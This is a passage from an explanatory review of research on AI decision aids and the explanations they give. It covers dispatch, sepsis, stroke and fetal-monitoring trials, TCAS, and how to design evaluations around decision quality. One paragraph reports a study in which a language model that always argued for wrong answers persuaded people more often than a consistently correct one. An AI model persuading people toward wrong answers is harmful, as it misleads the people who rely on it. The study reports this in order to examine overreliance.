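During live traffic, the controllers were less interested in explanations. Only half clearly wanted one when they disagreed with the AI. One said an explanation could completely change a decision, while another saw no need for reasons after rejecting the advice. When they agreed with the AI, seven of the eight didn't need an explanation, and the other wanted one only on request. Skipping explanations after agreement saves time, but it leaves shared mistakes unexamined. The pathology experts described earlier were most confident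 in their wrong answers when the AI had made a similar mistake.

One controller suggested a "Why?" button, and another wanted explanations at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert. A button keeps the screen clear, but it may go unused, as often happened with the optional display in the vehicle experiments.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Online participants looked at 24 photos of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer.

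Of the 102 people in the final analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 also saw explanations. For half of the meals, those 65 people saw four photos of meals that the AI had identified as similar. For the rest, they saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
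| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more when it explained its advice with a list of ingredients than when it showed similar meals, and more of them called the list helpful. But they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the list (p = .01). The similar meals let a person see that the AI had confused churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the list, and people would have accepted 15 more of every 100 wrong recommendations than with similar meals.

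That choice wouldn't necessarily lead to worse decisions overall. Accuracy across all the meals did not differ significantly between the two explanations. People also did three points better with the list when the AI was right. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the list is the better choice for an AI that is right in a share *p* of cases when

3 × *p* > 15 × (1 − *p*)

or when the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. The ratings failed to show that the two explanations led to different kinds of mistakes, which matters most when accepting wrong advice is especially dangerous.

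The ratings did favour the better option in another comparison. People trusted the AI more with explanations than without (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). A researcher with only the ratings couldn't have known in which of these comparisons the higher-rated option was also the more accurate one.

Preferences also changed with the task. Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, which forced them to study the explanations. This time, 62% preferred the similar meals, though people predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. Eleven others made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight also preferred the similar meals. The researchers suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more closely. Interviews may have the same effect, since a clinician discussing an explanation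 with a researcher has more time to look at it than one treating a patient.

### Ratings and behaviour in the same people

A display can get better ratings on average even if the people who rate it highly don't use it more than others do. In the sepsis and Vienna experiments, doctors' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations had influenced them.

Doctors don't necessarily look more at the explanations they call useful, either. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) asked the doctors in the mock ward to rate the explanations they had seen. The average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. For all four kinds of explanation, the researchers found no correlation between the ratings and how often doctors had looked at it. With 19 doctors, they could have missed a modest correlation,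 and doctors may need only a glance to take in a good explanation.

People may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six kinds of AI output and often understood less than they thought.

Ratings are sometimes only weakly linked to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often to make their final decisions (r = .26). Ratings therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often people used explanations. People who were less willing to rely on the AI tended to use the underlying evidence instead. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that raises trust may discourage such checking.

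### Why counting studies doesn't settle it

Reviews generally find that explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI's explainability and people's trust in it. This correlation doesn't show whether people should have trusted the AI more.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of explanations and clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies and showed no clear effect in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the explanation. The evidence is thin. One study included only two physicians, and another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

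In Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging, explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments (73%), and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies (68%). These similar percentages don't show that trust and accuracy rise together, because the two counts cover partly different sets of studies. According to the review's list, 24 studies measured both outcomes, nine measured only trust and ten measured only performance.

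Based on the totals alone, trust and performance could have risen together in as few as four or as many as 23 of the 24 studies that measured both. The minimum assumes that trust rose in all nine trust-only studies and performance improved in all ten performance-only studies, which leaves 15 rises in trust and 13 improvements in performance among the 24.

Even if average trust and average accuracy both rise in a study, the people whose trust rose may not be the ones who decide better. For example, an explanation might lead half of the doctors to trust an AI two points more and get two fewer decisions right per hundred, while the other half trust it no more than before but get eight more right. Average trust would rise by one point and right decisions by three per hundred, even though the doctors whose trust rose did worse. To detect this, researchers have to compare trust and accuracy for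 each person, and preferably for each case.

Accuracy can also improve without a clear change in confidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which emergency and internal medicine physicians read X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with marks on the image (p = .042). Their confidence in their diagnoses did not change significantly.

Another problem with the count of performance improvements is that Ud Din and colleagues accept comparisons with no AI as well as with unexplained AI. Comparing explained advice with no AI measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, not the effect of the explanation alone. In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Explained recommendations therefore raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over no AI, but 22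 of those points came from the recommendations alone.

Similarly, the review counts the neurosurgeons' improvement over working without AI as a positive result for explanations, although they had achieved nearly all of it with the AI's prediction alone. Comparing explained advice with no AI can even hide harm caused by the explanation. If advice adds ten points to accuracy and its explanation takes away four, accuracy is still six points higher than without AI.

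Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly examined whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice, the benefit that matters most for overreliance. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, had no effect in one and had mixed effects in one.

### What performance scores leave out

Researchers who judge an aid only by decision quality may learn that it failed without learning why. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists gave poor ratings to several kinds of explanation for prostate scans, mainly because the highlighting was in the wrong place. A companion study found that such explanations didn't help radiologists detect more lesions. The ratings agreed with the performance results, and the radiologists' comments showed what needed fixing. Fennedy and colleagues describe a similar problem with explanations of predicted take-off delays. Controllers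 complained that the factors on display weren't relevant to their work, and improving the chart's appearance wouldn't have fixed that.

Interviews can also reveal why people reject good advice. A hospital's records might show that doctors override a heart-trace read-out, but not that their teachers told them to ignore it. If the hospital displays a more accurate algorithm's output in the same place, doctors may ignore that too. The UK clinicians seemed to think of AI as different from the read-outs they distrusted, so telling them what had changed might help more than explaining each diagnosis.

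People's comments may help predict whether they will use a tool at all. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, several clinicians said they would be reluctant to use a tool because its explanations took too much effort to understand. Clinicians also skipped long or repetitive explanations. This is useful for a hospital to know before buying a system for its emergency department, where people have even less time to read. Still, stated intentions do not reliably predict use, and the US Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used their automation.

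Operators' ratings of an aid can sometimes reflect its quality when their reliance on it doesn't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When people didn't learn whether their answers were correct, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that was always right. People's ratings of the models mostly followed how much they relied on them, but the ratings still reflected the models' quality somewhat even when reliance did not. If operators start to rate an aid lower while still accepting its advice, it may be worth checking whether the advice has got worse.

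## Trials and records from emergency services and flight operations

In a live service, researchers can judge advice by its outcome, such as whether the ambulance went to the sicker patient or whether two aircraft avoided a collision. Few have done this with tools for dispatchers. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review of the field, describes prospective evaluations as uncommon. Existing trials usually compare staff who get an alert with staff who don't, so they can show whether the alert helped but seldom whether an explanation helped.

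### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops at home, the dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that transcribes each call and estimates the chance of cardiac arrest second by second. When the chance passed a threshold, a prominent alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert gave no reasons, and the dispatcher could ignore it or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor.

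For 16 months, a computer decided at random whether to show or hide each alert. The main analysis covers 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't (p = .15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes either way. Dispatchers were also about equally likely to start giving instructions for chest compressions with the alert (64.8%) and without it (61.9%).

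Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. It was also about 20 seconds faster. But dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the same point, so the alert saved about two seconds.

The calls that the researchers analysed left little room for improvement. The software had flagged every one of them, and Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that it tended to miss the same patients as the dispatchers. So these were mostly arrests that dispatchers would recognise anyway. Obeying every alert would have raised recognition by 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 10-point gain the trial was designed to detect. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the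 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

### The cost of obeying false alarms

Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of emergency calls, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alerts than correct ones. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 calls, about 66 of which would be cardiac arrests.

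| | Arrests caught | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 51 | 15 | 40 | 56% |
| Software | 56 | 10 | 258 | 18% |

The main result excludes these false alarms, as Blomberg and colleagues had decided in advance. False alarms account for most of the 4,588 calls dropped from the 5,242 that were randomized. Every alert in the remaining calls was correct, so a dispatcher who followed them all would have scored 100%, like operator A with an aid that never makes mistakes. The comparison can therefore show underreliance on the alerts but not overreliance.

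The researchers separately estimated the effect of acting on every alert in both groups. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but they would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who weren't in arrest, increasing the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. They had already sent a full response to nearly two thirds of the patients with false alarms, presumably because many of those patients were seriously ill.

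These figures make the dispatchers' behaviour look more reasonable. When an alert would have changed what they did, it was right in about 54 cases out of 1,573, or 3%. Obeying the alerts is still the better policy if missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as sending an unnecessary full response. That may well be true when ambulances are available, but it's less clear when other patients are waiting for them. The estimate leaves out the time dispatchers would have saved on arrests they did recognise, and the time they would have spent on false alarms.

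*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) suggests that dispatchers ignored the alerts partly because they couldn't see which words had triggered them or the software's level of confidence. The paper proposes highlighting the most influential phrases, which might remind a dispatcher of something she had dismissed earlier in the call. Two of its authors had initiated the tool. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Hildt points out that no empirical study has examined why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts.

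Amann and colleagues also argue that, without an explanation, a dispatcher who disagrees with the software can only obey it or refuse. But they mention that the protocol lets dispatchers check an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. That takes a few seconds and is a more direct test for cardiac arrest than a highlighted phrase. If dispatchers didn't ask, they may have needed more training rather than an explanation. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have provided more training.

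### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

In the Swedish trial, the advice was a marker beside the waiting patient with the highest risk score. Spangler and colleagues analysed 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the worst vital signs 68.3% of the time with the marker and 62.5% without it. Because ties counted as correct, choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The marker nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

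Dispatchers also decided faster with the marker. The median time from entering the patients into the comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without it. The chosen patient's total wait for dispatch was 29 minutes instead of 32. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse these times, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

Dispatchers chose the marked patient in 80.9% of 660 situations and overrode the marker about 126 times. The researchers estimate that if dispatchers had always followed the marker, 72.2% of their choices would have been right, and they would have made about 26 more right choices. So dispatchers with the tool did better than dispatchers alone but worse than the tool alone, as people working with an AI often do. Some overrides may have been sensible for reasons that vital signs don't capture, since dispatchers discussed the patients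 with the nurses who had taken the calls.

The marker's colour was a useful guide to when to override it. Red markers, which meant high confidence, pointed to the right patient 78.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for orange ones (p = .004). Dispatchers followed red markers 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had always followed red markers but kept their actual choices when the marker was orange. They would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as if they had followed every marker. Overriding orange markers reduced accuracy very little, and overriding red ones accounted for about nine tenths of the lost accuracy. Dispatchers could have used their own judgment in roughly half of the situations and still gained nearly all the accuracy the tool could add.

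The colours may have been too vague, since a colour doesn't show how much more reliable one recommendation is than another. The students in the vehicle experiment did respond to confidence labels, but they knew the percentages behind them. Every marker came with the option to click for more information, so the trial doesn't show whether the option helped.

The main result is only just statistically significant (p = .047; 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.00 to 1.63). The researchers estimated some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they say that different random numbers can make the result non-significant. They also stopped before reaching their target of 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

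Some dispatchers may also have pressed the button again when no marker appeared. The tool put repeat comparisons of the same patients in the same group, but adding another patient could get around this. The final marker group had 660 situations and the other group had 585. Of the 350 comparisons that the researchers excluded because no ambulance went out before the next comparison, 200 had started in the group without markers (p = .01). The patients in the two groups were similar, so the researchers doubt that this imbalance biased the results, but it does suggest that dispatchers wanted to see the advice.

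They may have followed it less as time went on. The odds that they chose the marked patient fell by an estimated 2% a month, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). At that rate, the odds would more than halve over the trial's 46 months, but the researchers treat the result as no evidence of change.

The Swedish advice was easier to accept than the Copenhagen alert. Dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose which patient would get the available ambulance, so following it never meant sending an extra one. They also had more to gain from it, because their own choices were only slightly better than chance.

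### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A hospital alert often has to change what several people do before it can help a patient. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a randomised trial of an alert in four children's emergency departments. The alert identified children likely to develop septic shock, in which an infection leads to dangerously poor circulation. Staff described it as valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial.

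Despite their approval, treatment was no faster with the alert, and septic shock was no less common. With the alert, 39.0% of the children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of staff suspecting sepsis, compared with 38.9% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of timely treatment runs from 39% lower to 88% higher.

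Other alerts have sped up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital where the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In another randomised trial, with 598 emergency patients, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients treated with the alert also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. That system automatically notified a pharmacist as well as flagging the patient's record, so the improvement may not have depended on a busy doctor noticing the flag.

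Better care doesn't always lead to measurably better outcomes. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a 2026 trial in which emergency physicians received AI feedback on their treatment of sepsis. Compliance with a US standard for sepsis care was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The trial covered 301 patients, so it could have detected only a very large change in deaths.

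A much larger trial, SCREEN, tested an alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert and 3.1% on wards without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert.

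The adjustment matters because the hospitals switched the alert on ward by ward, in random order. Patients with the alert so tended to arrive later, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The adjusted figure may be closer to the truth, but it depends on how well the statistical model separates the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. After adjustment, the alert was also associated with more emergency resuscitation calls, more patients starting dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can promote.

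Staff could check the SCREEN alert against three observations on the patient's chart, which is harder with a risk score that combines many factors. If explanations help by making advice quick to verify, alerts based on simple rules should have an advantage. But SCREEN compared a visible alert with a hidden one, so it doesn't test this, and neither do the other sepsis trials.

### When the comparison depends on the response

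Some of the most impressive results come from studies that compare patients whose alerts got a response with patients whose alerts didn't. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, software raised alerts for 2,906 ward patients. Of the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest.

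These percentages come to about 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the other. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone reassessed them, might have been counted in the second group for that reason alone. A few such cases would account for much of the difference. Staff may also have responded less often on nights when the ward was short-staffed, which could make arrests more likely. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but adjustment can't fully replace random assignment.

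The evidence for the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, has a similar weakness. A study in five hospitals linked staff confirmation of its alerts to lower mortality, but staff weren't assigned at random to confirm some alerts and ignore others. US regulators have since cleared the system, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

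Researchers can avoid this problem without a randomised trial by comparing patients just above an alert's threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that did this with an alert for deteriorating patients. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, a nurse and a physician met to discuss the case. Just above the threshold, escalations in care were 10.4 percentage points less common than expected without the alert. This is weak evidence about the alert's effect on the sickest patients, whose scores are far above the threshold, and the meeting may have mattered more than the score.

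### Faster treatment for strokes

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy), but this works less well the longer the patient waits. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a randomised trial with 243 patients, in which thrombectomy started 11 minutes sooner after hospitals introduced software that checks scans for these blockages. The hospitals paired the software with secure messaging, so some of the time saved may have come from reaching the whole team at once.

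*CATalyze-AI*, one of two 2026 studies with less clear results, compared patients at two local hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced a similar tool. The main outcome, the time from a patient's arrival to the transfer request, did not change significantly, but the time from the scan to the request fell by about seven minutes. This suggests that the tool sped up the step it was designed for, but that delays before the scan kept the benefit from showing in the main outcome.

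*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* also found shorter treatment times but no measurable improvement in patients' outcomes. The study had no control group, so it can't rule out either a benefit or a harm. Stroke treatment depends so much on time that a faster start is a reasonable sign of better care, but it doesn't show that the tool helped doctors choose the right patients.

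### An aid that reads like its user

During labour, midwives and doctors watch a continuous trace of the baby's heart rate for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) tested software for analysing the trace at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland (*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*). The software colour-coded patterns by severity and alerted staff to worrying ones, which gave staff some indication of the basis for its advice.

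The trial enrolled about 46,000 women and was far larger than either dispatch trial. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* reports no significant difference in serious harm to newborns or in children's development up to age two. It also suggests that this result is open to doubt because the same staff cared for women with and without the software and may have learned from it to read traces better unaided. The same could have happened in Copenhagen. Spangler and colleagues looked for such learning in Sweden by checking whether dispatchers improved over time in situations without a marker, and found no sign of it.

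The software may also have had little to add because it measured the features staff already look for. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* cites a review that compares such tools to a second reader with similar instructions. A second reader helps most when the first is tired or distracted, or when the two make different mistakes. In Copenhagen, too, the software's higher sensitivity was less useful than it seemed because it mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers also recognised.

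Newer models learn from babies' outcomes instead of imitating human readers, but they aren't accurate enough yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* reports that when the models compare a baby who develops a problem with one who doesn't, they typically rank the first as higher risk 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models have not entered routine use. Explaining their advice wouldn't make it more accurate, although it might help staff notice when it was wrong.

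### Commands that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives urgent commands without reasons, and pilots have to follow them. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, a voice says "traffic, traffic", which gives the pilots time to look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, the voice says "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and the instruments show how fast to climb or descend. By then the two aircraft may be only 15 to 35 seconds from the point where they are closest.

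Under international rules, pilots must follow the command immediately, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do something else, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. The system's calculations assume that pilots will start to respond within five seconds, which leaves no time to read an explanation. The systems on the two aircraft also coordinate their commands, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who overrides a command can therefore make the other pilot's command dangerous.

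On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on converging paths at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

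Germany's accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the international rules, later made it clearer that the TCAS command takes priority. A short explanation, such as "other aircraft descending", might have helped the Russian crew, but without a clear rule they would still have had to weigh it against the controller's instruction in a few seconds. The controller had also given them the wrong position for the other aircraft.

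Most TCAS commands, like most of the Copenhagen alerts, come when ignoring them would not have led to disaster. But obeying a TCAS command usually requires only a brief change of altitude, and ignoring one could kill hundreds of people, so a high rate of false alarms is much easier to justify. Pilots also practise their response in simulators. A hospital or dispatch centre that wanted its staff to obey alerts as reliably would need alerts that require equally little to obey, and most of those tested so far use up staff time, drugs or ambulances.

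Even with TCAS, pilots often don't fully follow commands. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes radar records from the Boston area in which only about one pilot in eight responded to a command to climb as quickly and strongly as TCAS was designed for. Most of the others moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and about a quarter moved the opposite way. Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb, though radar records can't show what each pilot saw. That decision can be a mistake, because the aircraft a pilot sees isn't always the one that triggered the command.

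Some wrong responses came from the wording of the alerts. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend less steeply, and some did the reverse. The designers replaced it with "level off, level off" so pilots no longer had to work out from their instruments which way to adjust.

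## How to design an evaluation around decision quality

Suppose a hospital is considering buying an aid for its emergency department's triage nurses, who decide whether each arriving patient sees a doctor immediately or waits. The aid recommends "now" or "wait". A more expensive version also shows the three readings that most influenced the recommendation, next to their normal ranges. The hospital wants to know whether either version would improve decisions on a busy shift.

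An experiment with simulated patients could answer this. The participants should be working triage nurses, who have knowledge about patients that the aid lacks. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

### Six groups of nurses

Researchers would randomly assign each nurse to get no advice, advice alone or advice with an explanation, and to have either 30 or 120 seconds per patient, which makes six groups. The time limits should be based on how long nurses in the department take. If they take about 60 seconds when they are free to choose and 30 on a busy shift, the 30-second limit is realistic and the 120-second limit puts almost nobody under pressure. Nurses could still answer after the limit, but the delay would lower their score.

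Each nurse would judge 40 patients twice, first without advice and then, several weeks later, in a different order and with whatever help their group gets. The first session shows how good each nurse is and what they would have decided alone, so they don't have to record a first answer under time pressure. The group without advice shows how much nurses' answers change just from seeing a patient again, which the tumour-cell experiment couldn't measure.

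Each nurse keeps the same time limit throughout, because participants in the alien experiment kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared. Each nurse also uses only one version of the aid, because a nurse who learned from the explanations which readings the aid uses could still apply that knowledge when the explanations were gone. Practice before the first session should continue until scores stop rising, and nurses shouldn't learn the right answers between sessions.

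A triage nurse also answers the phone, talks to relatives and watches the waiting room. The simulation should include some of this work, and researchers should score it, because an explanation that improves triage decisions is of little benefit if nurses using it fail to notice a patient collapsing in the waiting room.

Researchers can give a short trust questionnaire at the end, as a secondary measure, and check whether the nurses who trusted the aid more also made better decisions. They should name decision quality as the main outcome before they see any results.

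| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does advice help nurses in a hurry? | Advice alone against no advice, both at 30 seconds |
| Does the explanation help them further? | Explained advice against advice alone, both at 30 seconds |
| Does the deadline change the value of the explanation? | The explanation's gain at 30 seconds against its gain at 120 |
| Can advice make up for lost time? | Advice alone at 30 seconds against no advice at 120 |
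| Would nurses do better to follow every recommendation? | Each advice group against the aid's own score |

### Right and wrong advice

The researchers need a standard for correct decisions that doesn't depend on the aid. The Swedish dispatch trial used vital signs that the model had not been trained to predict. For triage, a panel of emergency physicians could judge who needed a doctor immediately, using each patient's full record for the 24 hours after arrival but not the aid's recommendation. Hindsight may lead the panel to classify some patients as urgent who looked well at first, but this bias would affect all six groups equally.

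The wrong advice should come from mistakes the aid has made, because invented ones may be too easy or too hard to spot. If the aid is right for 80% of the department's patients, 8 of the 40 simulated patients should come with wrong advice. Researchers can then score the cases with right advice and wrong advice separately. Here are some invented results for nurses with 30 seconds, scaled to 100 patients.

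| | Right decisions when advice was right | Right decisions when advice was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82% |
| Explained advice | 75 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 84% |

With the explanation, nurses catch more mistakes but also reject slightly more good advice, for a net gain of two points with this aid. If half of the advice in the experiment had been wrong, as in the hotel review study, the same behaviour would have produced scores of 62.5% without the explanation and 69.4% with it, and the explanation would have looked more than three times as valuable. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the scores would be 91.8% and 91.3%, so the explanation would do slight harm.

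Researchers who have the separate scores can therefore recalculate the result for any rate of mistakes. This assumes that people check equally carefully at every rate, but the vehicle experiments suggest they don't. It's better to use the real rate and add extra mistakes only when real ones are too rare to study.

### Charging for delay

Leaving a seriously ill patient in the waiting room usually does more harm than sending a healthy one straight to a doctor. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give each missed case a loss of 1 and each false alarm a loss that depends on how harmful it is by comparison. Their measure has no charge for time, but it's easy to add one. For every hundred patients,

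loss = missed urgent patients + 0.2 × false alarms + *d* × average seconds per decision

Here a false alarm does a fifth as much harm as a missed urgent patient, and *d* is the harm from delaying all hundred patients by one second, measured in missed urgent patients. The table splits the invented errors into false alarms and missed urgent patients, and adds decision times. A lower loss is better.

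| | Missed urgent patients | False alarms | Seconds per decision | Loss if *d* = 0 | Loss if *d* = 0.1 | Loss if *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5 | 20 | 25 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Advice alone | 4 | 14 | 20 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Explained advice | 3 | 13 | 28 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11.2 |

The explanation reduces the loss from errors by 1.2 and adds eight seconds, so it is worth having as long as *d* is below 1.2 ÷ 8 = 0.15. Advice alone is better than no advice at any value of *d*, because it improves decisions and saves time.

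Nobody knows the true value of *d*, and researchers who chose it after seeing the results could determine which option comes out ahead. Researchers could instead ask clinicians for a plausible range in advance and then report the break-even point. Ben-Michael and colleagues do something similar with the weight given to false alarms. They identify the weights for which the data can rule out that people decide better without the AI, those for which the data can rule out that people decide better with it, and those for which the answer remains unclear.

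The time penalty *d* should probably be higher on a busy shift. If ten patients are waiting for the same nurse, spending eight more seconds on each of them delays the tenth by 80 seconds. An explanation could therefore be worth reading on a quiet night but not on a busy Saturday evening. A single value of *d* is also crude because a minute's delay matters far more for a heart attack than for a sprained ankle. With enough data, researchers could set a separate penalty for delays to urgent patients.

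### The best score the nurses could have had

Whether 82% is a good score depends on the highest score possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always chooses whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right.

Suppose that out of 100 patients, nurses alone are right about 75 and the aid is right about 80. They agree on 65 patients and are both right about 60 of those. They disagree on the other 35. In 20 of these patients, the condition shows mainly in their readings, and the aid is right about 17 of them. The other 15 have a visible sign that the aid has no data on, such as grey skin, and the nurse is right about 12 of them.

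Someone who always followed the aid would score 80. The framework calls this the baseline, meaning the better of the person's score and the AI's. The ideal decision-maker would follow the aid for the first 20 patients and the nurse for the other 15, and score 60 + 17 + 12 = 89, which is the benchmark. Combining the aid's and the nurse's judgments can therefore add nine points to the baseline. Nurses with advice alone score 82, so they gain two of those nine points.

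The framework splits the other seven points into two losses. Suppose these nurses followed the aid in 25 of the 35 disagreements instead of the ideal 20. If they had chosen the best 25, they would have followed it for all 20 patients in the first group and five in the second, and scored 60 + 17 + 1 + 8 = 86. They lost 89 − 86 = 3 points by following the aid too often, which is the reliance loss. They lost the other 86 − 82 = 4 points by following it for the wrong patients, which is the discrimination loss.

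| | Advice alone | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which nurses followed the aid | 25 of 35 | 21 of 35 |
| Actual score | 82 | 84 |
| Best score at that rate of following | 86 | 88.4 |
| Reliance loss | 3 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination loss | 4 | 4.4 |

In this example, the explanation made nurses follow the aid less often, but it didn't make them better at telling when to follow it. The hospital might do as well by buying the cheaper version and telling nurses that the aid is right 80% of the time. If the explanation had reduced the discrimination loss instead, telling nurses the aid's overall accuracy would be a poor substitute.

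The split can also change how we interpret real experiments. In one experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. A reanalysis using the framework showed that people had followed the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

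In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers. The experiment therefore had little chance of finding complementarity, whatever explanations people saw. A hospital could discover the same problem from its nurses' first session, before paying for the second.

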